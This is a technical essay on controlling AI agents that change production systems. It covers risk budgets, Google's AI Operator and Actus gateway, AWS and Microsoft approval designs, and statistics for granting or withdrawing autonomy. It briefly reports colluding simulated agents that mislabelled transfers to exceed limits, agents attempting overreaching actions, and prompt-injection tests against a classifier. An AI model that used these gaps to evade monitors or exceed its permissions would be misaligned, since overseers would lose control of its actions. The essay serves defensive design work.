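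A cautious way to set p is to use the highest failure rate that the record doesn't rule out. If an action has run n times without failing, that rate is about 3 ÷ n at 95% confidence. The agent would need 300 clean restarts to justify a 1% failure rate, and 150 clean configuration changes to justify 2%. A team that migrates its schema once a month would need over eight years of clean migrations to justify 3%. The record will never justify a low charge for rare actions, so a person should decide.

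Even a long record can mislead if the next action differs slightly. A Google engineer released a configuration change worldwide after a lighter canary than usual, because nobody considered it risky. The change combined a new feature with a rare keyword, and programs across the company began crashing repeatedly. The feature had passed a thorough canary earlier, but without the keyword. The engineer happened to see complaints and reversed the change within five minutes. Google concluded that changes need thorough canaries however risky they seem. This is also a reason not to loosen the limits on blast radius and rate for actions with a low p.

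The agent shouldn't be able to influence its own charges. When colluding agents in Mohammadi's simulation labelled final transfers as refundable, 77% of runs went over the limit. The service that sets charges should classify each action from the command itself, and apply the highest plausible charge to any command it doesn't recognise. The team that wants the changes shouldn't set the charges or B, just as it shouldn't set the weights in a risk score.

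### The agentic autonomy budget

Every action that doesn't fit the risk budget goes to a person, so a tight budget works only if enough people are available. The "Agentic Autonomy Budget" in *Beyond Code Generation* therefore treats money, risk and human attention as three limits on the same agent. Among the possible ways of doing a task, the company picks the one with the highest

value − λ × money − μ × expected failure loss − ν × human attention,

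where λ, μ and ν are weights, subject to mandatory rules on security and reliability.

In this invented example, there are three ways to shorten the payment timeout, all costs are in dollars, and all weights equal 1. The change has the same value whichever way it is made, so the best option is the one with the lowest total cost.

| Plan | Computing | Expected failure loss | Engineers' time | Total |
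|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy after the usual tests | 5 | 200 | 0 | 205 |
| Add a test with a slow bank | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Ask an engineer to review | 5 | 80 | 60 | 145 |

The extra test is the best choice. If nobody has thought of it, review is the next best. But suppose an outage is keeping the engineers busy and the company raises ν to 3. Review now costs 265, and the formula favours deploying after the usual tests. The agent would get more freedom just when the system was in trouble. The risk budget should therefore be a limit that stops the agent, not only a cost that the formula can trade for other savings.

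### What companies use today

The fixed limits are established practice. SRSly had been running for nine years when Perot and Schulman described it, and they report that it prevented many outages, though they don't give a number. Meta's daily caps on automated code changes are another example. Neither system requires anyone to estimate expected loss.

The ledger of expected losses and the autonomy budget are still proposals. Mohammadi and Zhang and colleagues tested theirs in simulations, and Chen tested one on a database built for the purpose. There seems to be no public account of a company that charges p × L for each production change and stops an agent when the total reaches a limit.

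Few agents have had the chance to work under a risk budget, because most cannot make changes. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systems that use language models to run online services. Fourteen only gave advice or processed data, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes. Those two were STRATUS and Nissist, which follows troubleshooting guides and leaves unsupported steps to engineers. Neither had undergone a controlled comparison in production. The only system in the wider literature with that kind of evidence was Narya, an older tool that predicts failures and takes preventive actions from a short list. Its evaluation lasted 15 months.

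A company could test a ledger without giving an agent any new powers. It would record the charge for every automated change, block nothing, and compare the total with the losses from errors those changes caused. If a year's charges came to 6,500 and the actual losses to 13,000, the charges would probably be too low. The company would also want to check the largest single loss, since one rare failure could account for most of the difference.

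## Both controls in one system: Google's gateway for automated repairs

Google combines the two controls for repairs that stop an outage. An agent called AI Operator works out what is wrong and proposes a repair, but it can't change production itself. It sends the proposal to a separate gateway, Actus, which checks the risk and either makes the change or asks a person. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe both programs in Google's white paper, along with a scale for how much an agent may do alone.

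### Five autonomy levels

An *autonomy level* states which steps a system may take alone and which need a person. Google has five.

| Level | What software does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Raises alerts | Investigates, decides and makes the repair |
| L1, assisted | Also investigates and suggests causes | Approves the repair and carries it out |
| L2, partial | Also carries out the repair | Approves each plan before it runs |
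| L3, high | Also approves the repair, in well-defined situations | Handles new kinds of problem and those that need several steps |
| L4, full | Manages the whole incident and changes its approach if a repair fails | Nothing during the incident |

The step from L2 to L3 matters most for separation of duties, because it removes human sign-off. The same agent can work at different levels. AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and L3 for minor incidents, and a failed safety check can move a request from L3 to L2 within seconds.

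The line between L3 and L4 is less clear. If a repair doesn't resolve the alert, AI Operator investigates again and makes a new plan, which is part of how Google defines L4. But it does this within a limited range of situations, and the white paper gives no example of a system at L4.

### One repair, step by step

Suppose the payment service runs at three sites, A, B and C, each able to handle 35 requests a minute. Together they receive about 25, or roughly eight each. Site A then loses most of its servers and can handle only three a minute, so five requests a minute fail.

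A read-only system spends about two minutes collecting recent changes, logs and similar past incidents. AI Operator runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how engineers handled such incidents. It displays its reasoning, and the engineer on call can comment or redirect it. If it can't find the cause, it hands over the incident with its notes. Here it concludes that site A is overloaded and proposes to *drain* it, which means removing it from the load balancer so that its traffic goes elsewhere.

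AI Operator has to choose from a list of repairs that Actus offers, such as draining traffic or adding capacity, and can't run a script instead. Actus fills in the details, produces an exact plan, and simulates it in a dry run. Google requires every tool that agents use to support dry runs.

Actus then runs safety checks. Google sometimes calls Actus an "Actuation Agent", but describes these checks as fixed rules, not a language model's judgement. The plan must relate to an open incident, which stops an agent from draining a site for no reason. This check gives little protection if the agent can also open incidents. The plan must also not conflict with another action. If an engineer is already draining site B, for example, draining A as well would leave only C.

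The remaining sites also need enough spare capacity. With A drained, B and C each receive 12.5 requests a minute, well below their limit of 35. At lunchtime, when 75 requests arrive each minute, they would each receive 37.5, which is over the limit. An overloaded site may crash instead of rejecting only the excess requests, so the drain could take down all three sites.

A plan that passes these checks may still be too risky to carry out at that moment. Google's risk assessment is based on deployments under way, other incidents, the time of day and the remaining error budget. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not publish a formula or threshold for it.

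If the incident is minor and the risk is low, Actus drains the site at L3. If the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, Actus lowers the request to L2 and refers it to an engineer. This is more useful than a refusal, because the engineer gets a finished plan and may be able to improve it. At lunchtime, site A receives 25 requests a minute and fails 22 of them. An engineer might move only 16 of the 25 to the other sites, which puts B and C at 33 each and cuts the failures to six a minute.

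Afterwards, Actus keeps querying the infrastructure to check whether the drain has finished, while AI Operator waits for a set period to check whether the alert clears. A drain can finish without helping, for example if the real fault is in a database that all three sites share. AI Operator would then try something else. Each attempt is another change to production, so one wrong diagnosis could lead to a series of harmful repairs that each pass the checks. Google also requires rate limits and automatic circuit breakers for agents, which should stop such a series early.

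Engineers can stop the agents with what Google calls the "Red Button". It can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 everywhere. Withdrawing L3 is the mildest option, since agents can still investigate and prepare repairs for a person to approve. Pausing everything makes sense when the agents may be causing the outage, but it could leave a drain half finished, and engineers lose the agents' help if the cause is something else. A sensible rule would let any on-call engineer press the button alone but require a second person to restore the agents' powers.

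### Which steps apply which control

Separation of duties comes from keeping the program that reasons apart from the program that acts. In the notation used for production changes,

executor(c) ≠ author(c),

because AI Operator writes the plan and only Actus can carry it out. At L2 an engineer approves, so three different parties propose, approve and execute.

At L3, Actus both approves and executes repairs. The EU regulation for financial firms requires approval to be independent of execution, so a bank that copied this design might need to separate Actus's checks from the part that makes the change. The risk of combining them seems small in practice, since approval by fixed rules involves no conflict of interest.

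A larger weakness is that Actus checks whether a repair is safe but not whether it will fix the fault. If AI Operator attributes a fault in site B to site A, and there is plenty of spare capacity, draining A passes every check. Users continue to see errors, and there is one fewer healthy site to serve them. An engineer at L2 might notice the wrong diagnosis, but one who reads only AI Operator's explanation may well believe it.

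The gateway rations risk through its capacity check, rate limits and risk score. These controls also apply to people's requests, because Google wants tools that can't take down production, whoever uses them. They aren't a full risk budget, since Google doesn't describe a running total of expected harm.

The downgrade from L3 to L2 connects the two controls because the estimated risk determines whether the change needs an independent human approver. This requires fewer people than sending every change to a human approver, but it relies on the risk score being right.

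### What Google does now

Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that AI Operator has run "across thousands of incidents", but they don't give an error rate or say how many repairs ran at L3, how many worked, or how many made things worse. In some of those incidents, a person may have approved the repair or the agent may have given up. Even if 300 were autonomous repairs that did no harm, the true rate of harmful repairs could still be as high as 1%.

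The white paper shows one failure, in which AI Operator misdiagnosed the cause of an incident and didn't stop it. Another language model then criticised its reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for improving it. The paper presents this failure alongside a success, but two examples don't show how common failures are.

Other accounts from Google are more cautious. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) walks through a simulated outage in which an engineer must confirm every change. The agent first proposes a restart, which fails. It then takes under two minutes to trace the fault to a recent configuration change, and writes a correction for the engineer to review. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas expect Google to rely less on confirmation as it gains confidence in its agents.

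In Google's *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, Zelesko, who heads the company's reliability teams, says that for repairs "we definitely want a human in the loop at this point" and that Google allows agents to do only a limited range of things in production. These statements are hard to reconcile with autonomous repairs at L3. Such repairs may be a small exception, which would fit a companion post in which Malesevic and Heiser, two of the white paper's authors, describe agents that fix problems autonomously "in some cases". Timing could also explain part of the difference. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas wrote in January, whereas Devineni's *Google Published Their AI SRE Blueprint* dates the white paper to 28 May.

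Part of the white paper argues that reliability engineers "must" adopt rollouts that adjust their own speed and AI-written patches that fix an outage without a rollback. It presents both as ways to handle an expected large increase in AI-written changes, not as finished systems with results.

Google does have figures for tools that only advise engineers. One tool suggests a single likely cause and ways to verify it. In a randomised comparison, it cut the mean time to mitigate (the average time before users stop being affected) by 10%. Another builds a dashboard for each incident, and the cut was about 44% for the incidents it supports. The 44% figure is harder to interpret, because those incidents may be easier than others and Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't describe a control group.

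AWS has published similar early results from nine teams in Amazon's advertising business, where mean time to resolution improved by 33% with automated diagnosis. People still made the repairs there, too.

None of these results measures autonomous repair, and they suggest that much of the time saving is possible without it. If an engineer is at a desk with a good diagnosis and a prepared plan, approval might take two of the remaining 34 minutes. Letting the agent act alone saves much more time when the engineer is asleep.

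### How AWS and Microsoft differ

Amazon Web Services and Microsoft sell agents for the same job and publish more of the rules than Google does. Their designs differ from Google's mainly in when a person has to approve an action.

| | Google | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a repair | Actus for minor incidents, a person for critical operations | A person, every time | A person or nobody, depending on the mode |
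| What decides this | The type of incident and the current risk | A fixed rule | A setting for each response plan |
| Permissions for the repair | Granted on demand for the task | Temporary, for the approved operation only | The agent's own, or the approver's |
| Deletions | No published rule | Refused even with approval | Blocked |

On 25 August 2026, AWS's agent gained the ability to change resources, according to the company's *What's new*. The feature is off by default, and a log links each action to the person who approved it. AWS explains that the agent proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps to undo it, and runs nothing before approval. AWS's *Document history* shows that by December the agent could also run a repair plan one stage at a time, so an engineer can stop after a stage that goes badly.

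Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, describes how AWS limits the agent's permissions. The customer gives it a role, which can be very broad, but the role is only a ceiling. For each approved action, the agent receives temporary credentials with

permissions = role ∩ AWS's list of supported actions ∩ the approved operation.

Approval of one network change therefore can't be used to make another. The agent also won't change the limits on its own permissions, even if a person approves.

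Takayama tested the agent on two simulated faults. In one, a network route was missing, and the agent restored it after approval. In the other, someone had deleted a firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent worked out the right repair but couldn't make it, because the operation wasn't on AWS's list. A closed list will sometimes block a good repair, so an engineer has to be available for those cases.

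Takayama also requested and approved the same repair, as Ana did with her agent, so nobody independent checked it. In another AWS design, one agent diagnoses the fault, a second writes a fix as a pull request, and a developer approves it before the pipeline deploys it. That process can require a second human approver, but a team probably won't want to wait for it during an outage.

Microsoft's agent for its Azure cloud can make changes in two of its modes. In Review mode it asks before changing infrastructure, and in Autonomous mode it acts and then reports what it did. Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends Review for production incidents, yet new incident response plans default to Autonomous. This default is less dangerous than it sounds because the agent starts with read-only permission, and someone must grant it more before it can change anything alone.

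A company can add rules for particular tools, such as "ask before deployments". But Microsoft's *Tool access policies* says that in Autonomous mode the agent approves "ask" rules automatically. In Google's design, by contrast, high risk overrides the agent's autonomy. An Azure customer could copy Google's downgrade with a *hook*, a script that runs before each tool call and can require a person's approval in either mode. The hook might check the error budget and spare capacity, and ask an engineer if either is low.

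Microsoft's *Security overview* describes a separation of reasoning from execution that resembles Google's but has a different purpose. Microsoft runs the two in separate computing environments so that an attacker who breaks into one can't easily reach the other. This limits the damage from an intrusion but doesn't add a second check of whether the repair is right.

### The emergency problem

A rule that ties an agent's autonomy to the error budget can delay repairs when they are most urgent. Suppose the payment service has used up its budget when site A fails at three in the morning. If every change needs sign-off once the budget is empty, the agent has to wake an engineer while five requests fail each minute.

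Google's engineers typically have five minutes just to acknowledge such a call, according to Carlesso and Medrano Llamas. If approval takes 20 minutes in all, with five requests failing each minute, the wait leads to 100 failed requests, a tenth of the service's four-week allowance.

Acting alone has a cost too. Say that a harmful drain costs 1,000 failed requests, and that the chance of one is 2% without review and 1% with it. Skipping the review then adds 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 expected failures, far fewer than the 100 from waiting. In general, the agent should act without waiting if

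r × d > (p₁ − p₂) × L,

where r is the number of requests failing each minute, d is the delay in minutes, p₁ and p₂ are the chances of a harmful repair without and with review, and L is the loss from one. Here the two sides are equal at a delay of two minutes. If an engineer will answer sooner than that, the agent should ask.

The remaining error budget doesn't affect this comparison, because when little of it is left, failures from waiting and from a bad repair both matter more, and the balance between them stays the same. For an ordinary change, such as a new feature, r is zero, so waiting causes no failures and a spent budget is a good reason to require sign-off.

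A spent error budget can still be a warning sign, because several recent outages may mean that the agent keeps misdiagnosing the fault, which raises p₁, or that there is little spare capacity, which raises L. But the gateway can check recent repairs and capacity directly. Google hasn't published how its risk score weighs the error budget, so it's unclear whether Actus would hold back a repair because the budget is spent.

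One answer is to exempt repairs that restore a known state, much as freeze policies exempt urgent fixes. This works well for the payment timeout, because restoring it to three seconds changes one setting back to a value that worked for a long time. It works less well for whole releases, because at 200 changes a day, returning to a version from six hours earlier undoes 50 changes, possibly including security patches. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" and prefer to switch off only the faulty feature. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas write that a normally safe rollback may be unsafe while a configuration change is being deployed.

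The exemption also leaves out useful repairs such as draining site A, which is easy to reverse and safe if the other sites have spare capacity, but doesn't restore an earlier state. A short list of permitted repairs, each with its own conditions, therefore works better than a general exemption for restorations. A newly written patch shouldn't be on the list, because nobody has seen it run in production.

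The second option is to make the repair first and have a person review it afterwards, as many companies already do with emergency changes. Microsoft's Autonomous mode allows this, but the repair is only reviewed if someone reads the report. Someone other than the engineer who let the agent act on its own should check each repair by the next working day and be able to withdraw L3 for that type of repair.

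The agent could also call the engineer, wait two minutes, the point at which the costs balance, and drain the site if nobody answers. Like Google's quota tool, it would treat silence as consent, but a drain with enough spare capacity is much safer to run by default than a quota cut. For a repair with a large worst-case loss, the system should keep calling people until someone answers.

Emergency access is for a different situation, where a person is available but the normal permissions are too narrow. It grants extra powers for a short time and records their use. In Microsoft's system, if the agent lacks permission for a repair, an administrator can let it run the command with the administrator's own credentials. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, the result names the person who authorised the command, and Microsoft states that the agent doesn't keep the administrator's permissions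 afterwards.

This is quick, but it blurs the separation of duties. The agent's restricted account is supposed to limit what the agent can do, but a tired administrator can remove that limit with one click. If the administrator also asked for the repair, one person has requested it, approved it and supplied the credentials. Microsoft also lets any user waive approval for a chosen tool within one conversation, unless an administrator has banned that tool everywhere, and suggests this as a way to give an on-call engineer a temporary override. An administrator can override a ban by adding a hook. The system logs each use, but someone has to remember to remove the hook afterwards.

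A time limit alone doesn't restrict the damage much. An agent that runs one command every ten seconds could run 360 in an hour of emergency access. AWS's approach of tying the credentials to a single approved operation is safer, and an engineer can still approve several operations in a row. Emergency access should exclude deletion, because it rarely stops an outage and may be impossible to undo.

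## How an automated system earns and loses the right to act alone

Removing the sign-off requirement for an agent's action makes that action a standard change, and somebody has to decide when the agent's record justifies this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval only when performance data show that an agent is reliable. This recommendation leaves open how much data is enough, and whether a long list of approvals shows reliability at all.

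### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an agent's changes to timeouts fail at a rate of ε. If the trials are independent, the chance of n changes in a row without a failure is (1 − ε)ⁿ. When that chance is 5% or less, an agent this bad would rarely produce such a record, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below ε. The condition is

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − ε).

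Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% or more takes 2,995. The 3 ÷ n rule for estimating the risk of an agent's actions approximates the formula behind these figures.

Many teams would settle for far fewer clean approvals. Taneja and Weber calculate in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) that ten can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. They work for Pheo, whose software checks each command an agent tries to run, and they acknowledge that it still uses ten as its default.

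An agent that completes 299 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate just under 1%. At 200 changes a day, that would mean almost two failures a day, so the company still needs a risk budget for the total. The trials must also resemble the work that follows. If all 299 timeout changes went live on quiet nights, they provide little evidence about how safe such changes are at a busy lunchtime.

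### What a reset costs

Under a strict rule, one rejection sets the count back to zero. Let E(N) be the expected number of approvals needed to reach N in a row, and let p = 1 − ε be the chance that each one is clean. Getting from N − 1 to N takes one more trial, and with probability 1 − p the agent has to start again:

E(N) = E(N − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) × E(N).

Solving this from E(0) = 0 gives the formula that Taneja and Weber use,

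E(N) = (1 − pᴺ) ÷ ((1 − p)pᴺ).

The first three rows below are theirs, and the last two apply the same formula to the payment timeout.

| Type of action | Failure rate to rule out | Clean approvals in a row | Expected approvals in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, tests, reading data | 10% | 29 | 202 |
| Ordinary shell commands | 5% | 59 | 392 |
| Business logic, dependencies | 2% | 149 | 965 |
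| Payment timeout | 1% | 299 | about 1,920 |
| Payment timeout, stricter limit | 0.1% | 2,995 | about 19,000 |

A team that can review 50 changes a day would spend over seven weeks on the 1,920.

These totals assume an agent that fails exactly as often as the limit. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% needs only about 350 proposals on average to reach 299 approvals in a row. But an agent that fails 2% of the time also reaches 299 eventually, after an average of about 21,000 proposals, or 105 days at 200 proposals a day. The 95% confidence applies to a single run of 299, and an agent that can start again after every rejection has no limit on its number of runs. A company that uses the reset rule should therefore look at the overall failure rate as well as the latest streak.

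Taneja and Weber mention two easier alternatives. One is to pool evidence. Their software counts each type of action separately for each resource, so changing a timeout in the payment service doesn't count toward the agent's record in the login service. With pooling, eight clean changes in each of 40 services would total 320, enough to meet the 1% limit. But the payment service might be the only one that depends on slow banks, and 312 successes in the other services would hide that difference.

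The other is Bayesian updating, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and adjusts it after every trial, so a rejection counts against the agent without erasing its history. If every failure rate is assumed equally likely at first, an agent with no rejections needs 298 trials before there is a 95% chance that its rate is below 1%. One rejection raises that to 472 trials, whereas the reset rule would require 549 if the rejection came on the 250th trial. A more optimistic prior would let the agent qualify after fewer trials, so whoever chooses the prior needs to be as independent as whoever sets the weights in a risk score.

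Taneja and Weber prefer the reset for now, partly because anyone can check it by counting.

### Actions too rare to earn trust

The actions that need the most evidence often produce the least, because they are rare. A schema migration that could destroy the payment records ought to have a failure limit of 0.1% rather than 1%. At one migration a month, ruling out a 1% failure rate would take 25 years, and ruling out 0.1% would take 250.

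Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, concludes that an irreversible action that could do wide damage can't earn more autonomy from its local record, even if every outcome so far has been good. Such actions stay above what she calls a permanent approval floor, where a person always signs off. Taneja and Weber also require a person's approval every time for 13 of their 33 types of action, including deletions, changes to access rights and deployments.

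The ban on deployments seems too broad for a company with good canaries. For many actions, it is quicker to limit the damage from a failure than to prove that failures are rare. If a bad timeout reaches only 5% of payments before the pipeline restores the old value, the company might accept a failure rate of 5% instead of 1%, and 59 clean trials would then be enough.

### What approval counts hide

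So far a clean trial has meant that a person approved the action. Jarmak recommends keeping three measures for each type of action:

- approval rate = approved proposals ÷ reviewed proposals
- unmodified approval rate = proposals approved without a human change ÷ reviewed proposals
- modification rate = proposals a person changed ÷ reviewed proposals

The approval rate alone can be misleading. Suppose the agent always proposes a timeout of one second, and an engineer always changes it to three before approving. The approval rate is 100%, but the unmodified rate is zero. Without sign-off, every change would have gone live with a one-second timeout. The record should also include what the engineer changed, because a wrong timeout is usually more serious than a spelling mistake.

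Combining types of action can hide a decline. In this invented example, the agent makes 100 proposals of each type every month:

| | Approved unmodified, March | Approved unmodified, April |
|---|---|---|
| Server restarts | 80 | 95 |
| Timeout changes | 90 | 75 |
| Both | 170 (85%) | 170 (85%) |

The total hasn't changed, but the agent has become noticeably worse at handling timeouts. The denominator should also include rejected and expired proposals, because otherwise the agent's record omits those failures.

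Jarmak traces one suggested threshold for promotion, 95% unmodified approvals, to a practitioner's article that gives no supporting measurements. If every edit corrected a mistake, one proposal in 20 at that threshold would have gone live with a mistake without review, or ten a day at 200 proposals a day. An approval rate is also hard to interpret without the sample size. Nine approvals out of ten and 90 out of 100 are both 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to nearly 100% for the smaller sample and 82% to 95% for the larger.

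A larger problem is that a hurried approval looks the same as a success. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 1,053 paid developers use its coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused the command, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about coding agents.

If reviewers notice only a share d of bad proposals, and nobody checks the outcomes, the company has to replace ε with dε:

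(1 − dε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

A 1% limit requires 299 clean approvals if reviewers catch every fault, 498 if they catch 60%, and 2,202 if they catch 13.6%. Reviewers may be more careful with production than in a paid test session, but a company won't know its own catch rate, d, unless it measures it.

Planted faults, like those suggested for testing a change advisory board, would measure how often reviewers catch bad proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds that the company should block the planted proposals before they can take effect, and track how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals.

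Taneja and Weber raise a related objection to their own method. It counts only trials that a person approved, so it measures how often the agent fails under review, while the company wants to know how often it will fail without review. They see no way to estimate the second rate from approval records alone. Outcomes help, and Jarmak would keep later rollbacks and incidents attached to the original approval. Jarmak would not promote an agent whose unmodified approvals and rollbacks are both rising.

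### Testing against past incidents

Google gets much of its evidence from past incidents. It shows the agent what was known at the time and compares the agent's repair with the right one. Software reconstructs a timeline of what engineers did from their chat messages, notes and typed commands.

The difficulty is knowing which repair was right. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe three grades of answer:

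- Gold answers are ones that human experts have verified.
- Silver answers come from software, which Google calibrates against the gold ones and holds to a minimum quality.
- Bronze answers come from software that follows rules of thumb.

An agent can score well against bronze answers by making the same mistakes as the software that produced them. Suppose it agrees with 95% of the bronze answers. Experts check a sample and find that the agent was wrong in 8% of the cases where the two agreed and right in 40% of those where they didn't. Its true score is

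0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 89.4%.

Google picks many different kinds of incidents for experts to check and uses the results to correct its estimates.

The tests run every night on recent incidents and help decide whether a new version of the agent may be released. A language model grades the reasoning, and fixed rules grade the final repair, which must match the gold answer exactly. An answer of "roll back" fails unless it names the right program and version. This strictness is useful, but an agent can also fail for draining a site when the engineer had solved the problem by adding capacity.

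Grading the reasoning matters because an agent can be right by luck. Zhao and colleagues cite OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark of 500 simulated failures. Agents named the correct service in 76.0% of cases, but gave a verified path from cause to symptom in only 61.5% and the full set of root causes in 20.7%.

Google requires sustained and statistically significant success against the gold answers before a repair can move up to L3, where the agent acts without approval. It doesn't publish the thresholds. By the formula above, a 1% limit would require 299 gold incidents for that type of repair with no mistakes, and more if the agent made any.

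Unlike live approvals, replays of past incidents let a company test a dangerous repair without risking anything and repeat the whole test in a night. But incident records are fullest where engineers suspected the cause and looked for it, a weakness that Zhao and colleagues call hindsight. A replay also can't show what the agent's own repair would have done to the system. Zhao and colleagues would therefore follow replays with tests on a simulated system, then with *shadow mode*, in which the agent works on live incidents but can't change anything, and finally with small, reversible changes in production.

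Hurried approval is a risk here too. Google collects gold answers by suggesting what the repair was at the end of an incident, and the on-call engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. This saves a lot of work, but a tired engineer may accept a wrong suggestion.

### Losing autonomy

Most proposals make autonomy slower to earn than to lose. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, recommends at least three, five and eight work cycles at successive levels before promotion. Demotion is immediate after a critical error, or after two cycles in a row with too many smaller errors, and any team member can order it without approval. As with the Red Button, one person should be able to reduce the risk alone, but increasing it should require agreement from others.

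*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) also has software demote an agent automatically, but requires both evidence and a person's recorded authorisation for promotion. One condition for promotion is that people correct the agent less often than they did three periods earlier. Taken literally, this would hold back an agent that has never needed correcting, because its correction rate can't fall below zero.

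A little evidence supports treating promotion and demotion differently. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) compared several policies on 100 simulated runs. One policy was designed to withdraw authority at once and restore it cautiously. When conditions suddenly got worse, it restricted the agent immediately and still gave authority back sooner than a symmetric policy. However, more of those restorations came while the agent's trust score was below the chosen threshold.

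One severe failure should be enough to demote an agent. For minor failures, a threshold on the failure rate works better, because even a good agent fails sometimes. Suppose an agent makes 50 changes a week with a true failure rate of 1%. Demoting it after any failure would mean demoting it in 39% of weeks. Requiring three failures in a week would reduce that to 1.4%. If the agent's failure rate rose to 10%, the three-failure rule would still demote it in 89% of weeks.

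Some warning signs appear before anyone has confirmed a failure. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage Kubernetes systems, hands an incident to a person after repeated failed repairs of the same object, after repeated attempts at forbidden actions, or when a change doesn't improve the signal that prompted it. Anthropic's coding agent already follows a similar rule. In its auto mode, a classifier model, rather than the user, allows or blocks each action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

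A demoted agent also needs a way to regain the right to act alone. Weber and Taneja require it to meet all the conditions again and receive a new authorisation. Adams and colleagues describe a 60-day record at Meta, from which old incidents drop out automatically unless the company has barred the runbook. Somebody could copy a demoted runbook under a new name, but the copy would have to build its own record from nothing.

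### When the model changes

An agent's record describes the agent as it was when the record was made. According to Jarmak, a new model version, new prompts or a change to the surrounding software each reopens the question of whether the agent can act alone. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, build this into a design for financial firms. Software regularly checks with the provider which version of the model is running, and a change can automatically end the agent's validated status. An agent without that status can't run.

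This is reasonable even when the new model is better on average, because it may still be worse at some tasks. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a benchmark, AstaBench, in which putting a leading model into existing agents slightly improved a general-purpose one and made several specialised ones worse. Teams had tuned the specialised agents to their old models. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) notes that an update can raise overall accuracy and still break something users relied on.

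Under the strict rule, though, an agent that makes ten timeout changes a week needs 30 weeks to complete 299 clean trials, and the provider may well release another model before then. If several agents use the same model, they all lose their autonomy on the same day, and the same reviewers have to check all their changes.

In *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, a minor change needs tests only of what it might affect, while a change to core behaviour may need a new evaluation of the whole system. It can be hard to tell which kind of change a new model version is, since the provider may not say what changed.

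*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the model version so that it can't change unannounced, logging that version with every decision, and replaying recorded faults before accepting an update. Suppose the old and new models propose the same repair in 290 of 299 replayed incidents. Engineers can then examine the nine differences, and the old record remains good evidence for the rest. The company could keep the old model running until they finish, then run the new one in shadow mode for a few weeks before letting it act alone.

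The old record shouldn't carry over if the replay shows that the new model behaves differently on one type of action. *Soei* (2026), a proposed system for coding agents, grants and withdraws autonomy by type of task, so an agent that got worse at timeouts after an update would lose only its autonomy on those tasks.

### Many narrow permissions or a few broad ones

Zhao and colleagues expect wider authority to come as many narrow permissions rather than as one agent that may do anything. Each permission would cover a reversible action, with conditions that software can check before and after. Jarmak also argues for separate permissions, because hundreds of clean restarts are not evidence that an agent can safely replace the passwords that services use to reach each other. Replacing those passwords could lock out the engineers who would have to repair the damage.

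Narrow permissions take a lot of work. With 100 types of action and a 1% limit for each, the agent needs 29,900 trials even if reviewers reject none of them. At 50 reviews a day, that takes 598 days. Testing each type separately also creates more chances to grant a permission by mistake. If all 100 types were exactly at the limit, about five would still pass a single run of the test. And every new tool needs new rules, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes with sandboxes, which confine an agent to a fixed set of resources.

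People may also pay less attention to the requests that rules still leave them to approve. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote standing rules for an agent and others reviewed every action. The rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but participants with rules approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40.3% in the other group. In the group with rules, 60% of all overreaching actions went ahead, counting those that the rules allowed or blocked automatically. The participants wrote their own rules, so rules written by a company's security team might work better.

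The alternative is to grant broad permission and check each action. Anthropic's auto mode blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and allows the rest. In the study with the dangerous command, it would have stopped the command 89% of the time, while people refused it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's researchers, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, argue that people should be able to monitor an agent and intervene, instead of approving every step. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approve fewer actions in advance than new users do but interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

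The remaining 11% is a problem if one of those commands deletes a payment database. Willison agrees that a classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but worries about attackers who hide instructions in what the agent reads. In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded. However, they covered only 72 scenarios, and repeated attempts at one scenario probably tend to fail together. No successes in 720 independent trials would rule out a success rate above 0.42%, but no successes in 72 would rule out only a rate above about 4%. Real attackers would also look for a scenario that nobody had tested. Willison would rather keep dangerous data and tools out of the agent's reach.

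Auto mode is for a developer's coding session, where someone is usually at the keyboard and can often undo a mistake. The closest equivalent in production is broad permission to make changes that the pipeline can reverse in seconds, with a risk budget limiting their total risk. That permission could cover changes to the payment timeout once they have a canary and a test with a slow bank. Schema migrations would still need a person's sign-off each time, however good the classifier is.
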